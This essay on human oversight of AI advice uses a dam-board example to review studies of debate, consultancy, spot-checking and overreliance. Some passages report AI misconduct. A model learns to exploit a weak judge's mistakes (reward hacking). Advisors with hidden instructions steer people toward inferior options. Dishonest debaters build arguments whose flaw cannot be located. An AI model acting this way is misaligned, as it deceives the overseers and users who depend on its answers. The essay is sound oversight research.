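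Much of the advice doesn't depend on the secret. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but that businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly anyway. Quantum computers were already a reason to do so. The discovery matters more for how fast to move, and the insiders disagree about that. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the British agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

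### When people do the checking

Most claims have no proof checker, so a person has to compare the advisor's answer with something else. Two experiments from 2026 show that the success of this comparison depends heavily on whether the person knows where to look.

Courts can grant a default judgment when someone who is being sued doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court lawyers spend about four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements, in a file that averages 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant that judges whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. Software then searches the original file for every quote and discards any it can't find.

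Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. They did 204 reviews with the assistant and 204 without, assigned at random. They judged about 88% of the requirements correctly without the assistant and about 94% with it, and they were 26% faster with it. Their accuracy improved most when they had to find a fact in a long file. For example, they made 62% fewer errors in judging whether the evidence supported the size of the debt. They gained almost no accuracy in comparing the amount requested with the amount in the original complaint, a task where they already knew where to look without help.

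The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, a percentage point less than the students who used it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from following a good advisor. The quotes made its answers quick to check, and the students caught most of its mistakes, though they also accepted some that unaided students avoided. Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. But a quote shows only what a file contains. If the advisor cites a favorable inspection report on the gate, the board can confirm the quote in a minute and still miss a later unfavorable one.

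In the second experiment, participants checked code without being told where to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one requirement but passed the supplied tests. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

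They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had simply skipped the checking:

| Stage reached | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
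| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Two more participants succeeded in other ways. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. In the second half of the experiment, after participants had seen their earlier results, they fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. They chose better checks and understood the results more often, though they were no more likely to do extra checking.

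The tasks were small and had planted defects, and the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate is weak evidence about programming in general. The reason for the failures probably applies more widely. A check is useful only if its result would be different when the answer is wrong. If the supplied example gives the right total with or without the refund error, passing it is no evidence that the error is absent (a likelihood ratio of 1), however often someone repeats it.

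Opening and closing the gate on a calm day would be a weak check for the dam board, because a gate that would buckle in a flood might still pass. Before paying for a test, the board should ask what result it would expect if the advisor were wrong. The advisor can suggest tests too, as long as someone else can see that a bad answer would fail them.

### Random spot checks

An advisor's analysis may contain hundreds of measurements, citations and calculations, too many for anyone to check. The board can check a random sample instead. If a share p of the components is wrong and someone checks n of them, then

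chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the components are wrong, a randomly chosen one has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that twenty randomly chosen components are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so checking twenty gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of components wrong | 5 checks | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
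| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 95% |

Twenty checks that find no errors are therefore only moderate evidence that the analysis is flawless. If the board had thought it equally likely that the analysis was flawless or that 5% of it was wrong, the checks would lower the probability that 5% was wrong from 50% to 26%.

These figures assume that the checker notices every error in the sample. If she noticed only 40%, roughly the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed, 20 checks would find an error 33% of the time instead of 64%. The sample must also be random, and the advisor must not know it in advance. A board that always checks the first page, or lets the advisor pick the examples, learns only about those parts. One way is to number the components after the advisor has finished and draw 20 at random.

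Spot checks are good at revealing general carelessness, but they can easily miss one decisive mistake. Suppose the analysis has 200 components and only the strength of the steel is wrong. Twenty random checks have a 10% chance of finding that error, which could reverse the conclusion. A proof checker avoids this problem by examining every step. The board can't do that, but it can have an engineer list the few numbers that the answer depends on most, check all of those, and sample the rest. A second AI system that looks for faults might also help choose the key numbers.

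### Claims that cannot be checked in time

The board can't usefully check some claims about the gate before it must act. The most direct way to test whether the gate would fail in a severe flood is to load it until it fails, which would destroy it. Testing with a smaller load is safer, but the board would still have to estimate what would happen under the full load.

Claims about very small risks are also impractical to check. If the advisor puts the chance of failure at one in 10,000 a year, the board would need to see about 30,000 years of operation without a failure before it could be 95% confident that the risk was no higher. Even with 300 gates of the same design, that would take a century. Nor can the board confirm that nobody has overlooked another way for the gate to fail, because successful tests can't show that every possible failure has been tested for.

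Other claims would be easy to check if there were more time. If a flood is due on Friday, the board can't wait for a load test that takes two weeks to arrange, but it may still be able to check part of the claim. If the advisor expects the arms to buckle because of unusually high friction in the hinges, a technician could measure the friction that afternoon. Normal friction would remove the stated reason for the warning, while high friction would support it, especially if nobody had suspected the hinges before. Even then, the board would have to take the advisor's word for how much friction the arms can withstand.

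## Does it help to hear a second AI argue the other side?

If a flood is due on Friday and nobody can test the gate before then, the dam board can still ask a second AI system to argue that the first is wrong. In the method AI researchers call debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model.

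### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems whose answers people can't assess unaided. It has four steps:

1. Both systems see the question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
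4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday. One AI system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller now has to judge only the point about passports, without hearing everything there is to know about beaches and weather. A strong opponent would have raised any worse flaw in Bali, so this single line of argument can stand in for all the others.

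Hearing a second AI argue the other side helps only if, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They give a mathematical case where this is true. Suppose one system claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can't count them but asks how many are below 500. If the system gives the correct figure, 95, its mistake must be in the upper half, and the opponent says so. The system then has to split the upper half, and the process repeats. After about ten splits, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

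In theory, debate makes a weak judge very powerful. A judge who can only check proposed answers can settle problems in the class NP, but with ideal debaters the same judge could settle anything in PSPACE, a class most experts believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

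To test whether an opposing expert makes any difference, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The expert is randomly assigned to defend the right answer or the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the expert would be right half the time.

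### Questions about a hidden story

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the stories and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, judges did equally well with both methods.

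A few months later, another experiment with the same kind of stories found that AI debaters could help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. They also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate with debate but less accurate with consultancy.

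Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI, on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In mathematics, logic and science, where everyone had the same information, it helped a little or not at all.

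A judge who hasn't read the story lacks facts that genuine quotations supply, so the benefit in the story experiments may have come more from finding evidence than from exposing bad reasoning. The dam board could expect a similar benefit if its two AI systems disagree about the contents of an old inspection report, but less if they disagree about how steel buckles.

### Judges who already have an opinion

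A board member who has defended the gate's certificate for years may not be as neutral as someone judging an unfamiliar science fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, heard from one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then judged the claims again.

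Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with a consultant. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The consultants did harm because they could talk people out of correct answers. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Across all the cases that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended up siding with the consultant in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. Being persuaded by the consultant was therefore only weak evidence that it was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

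Consultancy also left people overconfident. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.335 (lower is better), compared with 0.231 after debate. Someone who always answered "50%" would have scored 0.25.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that these aircraft had never existed. People in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a change that large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy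 fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The contrast between the groups is weaker than it looks from these figures. The debate group improved by 16.3 points and the consultancy group lost 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points, but more than half of that comes from the debate group starting ten points lower. If people were guessing and the low start was partly bad luck, their scores would probably have risen somewhat anyway. The final scores were only about nine points apart. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups that small, a nine-point gap could easily be chance. The debate group's final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than tossing a coin, since 92 people guessing would score at least that high about 9% of the time.

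Carro and colleagues also tested whether hearing a debate on one question improved people's answers to a related one. Accuracy in this group was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. People who instead answered the question they had heard debated scored 57.6%, and because the two results are so close, Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer. But the experiment leaves that open, because the groups were too small to show that the two results are equal, and 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons).

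I trust the direction of these results more than their size, because Rahman and colleagues also found a gain with debate and none with consultancy.

### Panels that vote

How a board combines its members' opinions after a debate also matters. Carro and colleagues collected people's separate answers and afterwards grouped them into small panels. With votes weighted by stated confidence, the panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

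Weighted voting gave the best result for human judges, but much of the gain came from the debate. Individually, the people whose answers went into these panels were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added roughly four points. It helped because confident people were more often right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right.

Discussing the question after the debate did not make groups more accurate: they were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The dam board could save time by having each member write down a verdict and a confidence level before anyone speaks.

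### An advisor that is usually right

Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, and a board would never choose such an advisor. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In one study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could talk to a chatbot whose own answer was right on three of the four. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This half got 73% correct in the end, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have got by copying the chatbot's answers.

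The arguments did help on the questions the chatbot got wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with AI judges, which were better at spotting a strong model's wrong answers when another model argued against those answers.

People had more time in the second study, in which 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%, while GPT-4 alone got 75%. The research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

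Hearing the other side can help a board catch an advisor's mistakes without improving its overall score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opposing argument leads the board to reject 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the advisor is right 75% of the time, the board gains 10 correct answers per 100 questions and loses about 4. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, the board gains 2 and loses about 5. Similarly, opposing experts made mock jurors doubt sound research as well as flawed research.

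### Checking the critic

The board might prefer to have a weaker AI model that it trusts judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tried this with eight models. When the models judged without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but no other model gained significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the commercial models already knew the answers, so they had little to gain. Panels made of copies of one model made correlated errors, and during discussion, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

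In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One strong model proposed an answer and defended it. A critic, which was not assigned a side, then said whether it agreed. In the comparison, the judge heard only the proposer, which defended its own answer rather than a randomly assigned one.

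They tested five pairs of strong and weak models. In three, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. In the other two, it made no difference. The three successful pairs had two things in common:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge treated the critic's speech as a set of claims to verify, and did not just summarise it as testimony.

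If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can verify the claim by working through the input or merely summarise it by noting that the critic disagrees. In the successful pairs, the judge did some checking of its own in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts it reached with a critic. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, so the critic's presence seems to have replaced the judge's own work.

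This is a promising hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held in the successful pairs and both failed in the others, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. The dam board can still apply the idea with little effort. If the critic objects that the analysis assumed the wrong grade of steel, someone should look up the grade in the file. Reporting only that "the second system had concerns about the steel" doesn't tell the board whether those concerns are justified.

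One critique was also enough. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, they also tested adding a second independent advocate for the proposer's side, which did not produce the same benefit as a critic.

### Letting the two systems settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems work together, rather than debate, to find the crux of their disagreement, meaning the particular premise or step on which their answers depended. Either system could then adopt the other's answer. The test used 620 difficult exam questions on which the two systems disagreed and one of them was right.

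Weak AI judges chose the correct answer 62.1% of the time after this procedure, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading two separate arguments. But in a comparison of judges of different ability, only the weakest did better than with debate, by 6.3 points. The stronger ones did about three points worse.

The judges contributed very little. The two systems almost always ended up agreeing, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the accuracy of the result depended almost entirely on whether the systems had agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". On average, the better system in each pair had been right on 64.6% of the questions before any discussion, so a judge who knew which system was better could have done slightly better by following it.

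Jiang and colleagues also assume that the systems are honest. If one is not, a friendly agreement removes the opponent that might have exposed it. The dam board could still use the first half of the procedure and ask the two systems to name the crux. If a technician can measure the crux, such as the friction in the hinges, the board doesn't need to rely on either system's opinion of who won.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

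Debate has a deeper problem when the honest side knows an argument is wrong but can't say where. Suppose the question is whether a number with several hundred digits is prime. Quick tests can show that it isn't, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts: the number has no factor below a certain size, and none from that size up to the number itself. At least one part must be false, but the honest debater may not be able to tell which, because finding out could be as hard as factoring the number.

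Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the dispute about primes below 1,000, the honest side could always find the half that contained the mistake, but here it can't. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the dishonest side can use an efficient strategy that leaves its honest opponent with a very hard problem. An AI system could divide a faulty analysis of the gate into two hundred plausible steps, and the judge would see only that the opponent couldn't point to the bad one.

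*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different roles for the two sides. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each, without having to identify the false one. The prover then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

Suppose an argument rests on ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't gain by challenging these estimates, because it has no better information about any single claim. But ten claims that are each 90% likely don't make a convincing case. If they were independent, all ten would be true only 35% of the time. The estimator has justifiably doubted the argument without finding the flaw.

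This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it holds only if the honest argument is robust, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A long argument that fails if any one step is slightly off may be impossible to defend even when it is correct. This gives the dam board reason to be wary of a long chain of steps even if no critic has found a mistake in it.

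### How far a debate should move the board

The board can treat the outcome of a debate as one more piece of evidence. Its estimate that the gate is unsafe was 67% after the advisor's warning. Suppose it now hears a debate and has to decide which side was right. If its verdicts are equally reliable for safe and unsafe gates, and its mistakes are independent of the advisor's, the estimate changes as follows:

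| How often debate verdicts are right | Estimate after the board picks "unsafe" | Estimate after it picks "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, as in Carro and colleagues | 73% | 60% |
| 70%, as in Rahman and colleagues | 82% | 46% |
| 88%, as in Khan and colleagues | 94% | 21% |

None of those experiments involved steel gates, so the board would need to run debates about old gates to find its own figure. The table probably also overstates the effect, because the judges' accuracy included what they knew beforehand, which the board has already counted in its starting odds. If two copies of the same model argue opposite sides, both may overlook the same corroded hinge.

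If the board assigned the second system to object, it will object whether the warning is right or wrong, so the fact that it objected isn't evidence either way, and only the content of its objection can count. If the system was free to agree, its agreement can be evidence too, provided it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the advisor.

A board that hears from only one persuasive advisor has less basis for judging whether the advice is right. Kenton and colleagues let a consultant choose which answer to defend, and the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant chose the right answer or a wrong one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found something similar with people. AI systems were as persuasive for false answers as for true ones when people were unsure to begin with, as a board that needs advice usually is. False answers were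 less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance fell. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. The critic also needed limits, because otherwise it could learn to exploit the judge too.

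The warning still deserves the weight that the advisor's track record supports, even if nobody argues against it. The board shouldn't count how convinced it feels after a long conversation with the advisor as evidence, because it might have felt just as convinced by a mistake. The board would learn more by asking a different system for one critique and spending the rest of the time before Friday checking the specific faults in that critique's list.

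## Do people give AI advice the right weight?

A dam board could know exactly how much weight a warning deserves and still give it more or less than that. Psychologists measure the weight people actually give advice by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and then asking again:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a board member guesses that the gate's arms will buckle at 150 tonnes. The advisor puts the figure at 200, and she settles on 165. She has moved 15 of the 50 tonnes between her guess and the advisor's, so her weight on the advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advisor, 0.5 if she averaged the two figures, and 1 if she adopted the advisor's figure.

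The best weight depends on how good the two estimates are. Let F be the average squared error of the member's first estimates and A the average squared error of the advisor's. If the errors are independent and neither source tends to err in one direction, the most accurate mixture has

best weight on advice = F / (F + A)

If the member and the advisor are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. If the member is typically off by 40 tonnes and the advisor by 10, F is 1,600 and A is 100, so the best weight is 0.94.

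Most people give too little weight to advice from another person. They typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward the advice, even where averaging the two would be more accurate, according to a 2006 review cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). An average of a third can hide large differences in how people use advice, since it would also result if one person in three adopted the advice outright and the other two ignored it.

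In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had watched a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible because participants in the 2019 research had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The advice in both papers was little more than a number, whereas a language model also supplies an argument for its advice.

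### Two kinds of mistake

Neither the average weight people give to advice nor the accuracy of their final answers shows whether they follow the right advice. People can overrely on an advisor by accepting wrong advice, or underrely by rejecting right advice. Suppose an advisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A board that accepts every answer also gets 80 right, and so does a board that rejects 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. However, the first board adopts every mistake the advisor makes, including any catastrophic one, while the second catches most of the mistakes but loses some good advice.

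In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Groups of three answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Some groups worked unaided. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with a short reason for each. The rest worked with Google's Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

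| | Overall | Where the model alone was wrong | Where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| With Sonnet's candidates | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the groups with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while it rose on safe plans. An overseer would usually prefer to catch more unsafe plans, even if that meant lower accuracy on safe ones.

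Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not have caused the whole change. The model that helped also differed somewhat from the one used to define "right" and "wrong" in the table. On two sets of factual questions, only the model used for the definitions could search the web. This may account for part of a 26-point drop in accuracy with Sonnet's candidates on one of those sets.

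The same data show how much a good combination could achieve. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, and someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided group would have been right on 78.0%. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). But nobody has found a reliable way to choose which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules, mostly based on how confident each side was, in 260 configurations. Even with the rule that scored best on the test in each configuration, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

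### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Overreliance has a clear meaning only where there is a right answer, and much expert work involves choosing between defensible options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who use AI agents still make those choices themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

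In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty specialists in causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had, spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four choices, each with two reasonable options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could weight farms equally or by production. For each choice, a coin toss secretly decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was told to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

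The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The coin toss therefore determined roughly 72% of the choices (the 86% who chose an option when the agent favoured it, minus the 14% who chose it when the agent didn't). When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

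According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI, in 77% of the decisions the AI agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst never took a side or asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

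The coin toss had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the leanings on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So an agent that influences only the steps of an analysis can still influence its conclusion.

I doubt that following the agent was a mistake for most of these analysts. Someone with no preference between two defensible options loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests, and the agent was useful in other ways. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. A cooperative that wanted a sound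 analysis should have preferred an analyst with the agent.

The cooperative would still be wrong to think it had received two opinions. Its analyst's signature suggests an independent judgement, but the analyst didn't make one on most of the choices. This matters more when many people use the same system. Without an assigned leaning, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs, so ten analysts who used it would probably agree, and a client might mistake that for ten separate confirmations. The choice between counting yield per hectare or per dollar was also partly about values. It depends on what the farmers are short of, and skill in statistics gives the agent no special authority on that.

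The analysts who switched sides are harder to defend. Each switched because of arguments from an agent that would have argued just as readily for the other option, so its preference was not evidence for either one (a likelihood ratio of 1). They couldn't have known that, and an agent that chose its side for good reasons would have deserved some weight. But if they had asked the agent for the best case against its own recommendation, they would have seen how little separated the options.

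The trial covered one task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The agent was also told to take a side, which a commercial product might not be. More experience did not reliably protect the analysts, though nearly a third of them had two years or less.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another 2026 experiment, in which one option really was better. Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate four options, such as fitness trackers or ways to handle criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI advisor. Advisors with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it by about five to eight times. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to one of these advisors called it helpful. So the dam board can't tell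 whether it relies too much on its advisor by asking its members whether they are satisfied.

### Saying "I don't know"

AI advice seems to make people much less willing to say they don't know when they lack an answer. In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could reply that they didn't know, and some could also see an answer from an AI model.

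People declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1% and 8% with it. Whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested made little difference. When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

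The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI would be wrong. The questions were about visual details in films, which seldom appear in the text that language models learn from, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Stronger models were often right on five of the six questions. The experiments therefore don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

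Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was bad, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. I don't think that follows, because whether relying on advice is sensible depends on what people could know beforehand. These participants had no record of this model's answers about films, but someone whose chatbot is usually right would have had a reason to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually correct.

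The experiments with money are better evidence of a mistake. Participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the first of these experiments, people with AI got 17% right, declined 2% and got the rest wrong, losing an average of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents. Both groups answered too often, and access to AI made the resulting loss nearly five times as large.

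### Doctors and research teams

Professionals often miss errors in AI output too. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with serious errors planted in them. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that physicians in the error-free group scored 90%, while those in the other group scored 76%.

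About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% did equally well in both groups, the planted errors lowered scores by about 20 points among the physicians who looked at them. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell from these scores whether bad advice was worse than none.

All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier version of the trial report. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training weren't enough to prevent automation bias. It can't show that the training made no difference, as Ashoo concludes, because every physician in it had been trained. Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught 15.8% of the false statements GPT-4o had made up, and 13% of the clinicians caught none.

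*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that randomly divided 288 researchers in 103 teams into three groups and tested them on work they do every day. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science study and find mistakes in its code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT without looking at the article, code or data.

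| | No AI | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is out of date, since these teams used models from 2024. The difference in major errors found by the first two groups is more interesting, because both consisted of capable researchers who were free to read everything. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many as teams without it, and a gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006).

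Assisted teams that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation, overreliance, though the difference may be due to chance. Members of assisted teams later said that AI had sped up their work, but their teams did not reproduce results or find a first error significantly faster than teams without it.

How people divide the work may matter more than how much they use the AI. In a small study by Ma and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, even if that meant leaving the test unfinished.

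### Overruling good advice

All these experiments tested whether people trusted AI too much, and most deliberately gave them bad advice. People also overrule advice they should have taken. Logg and colleagues found that experienced national security forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

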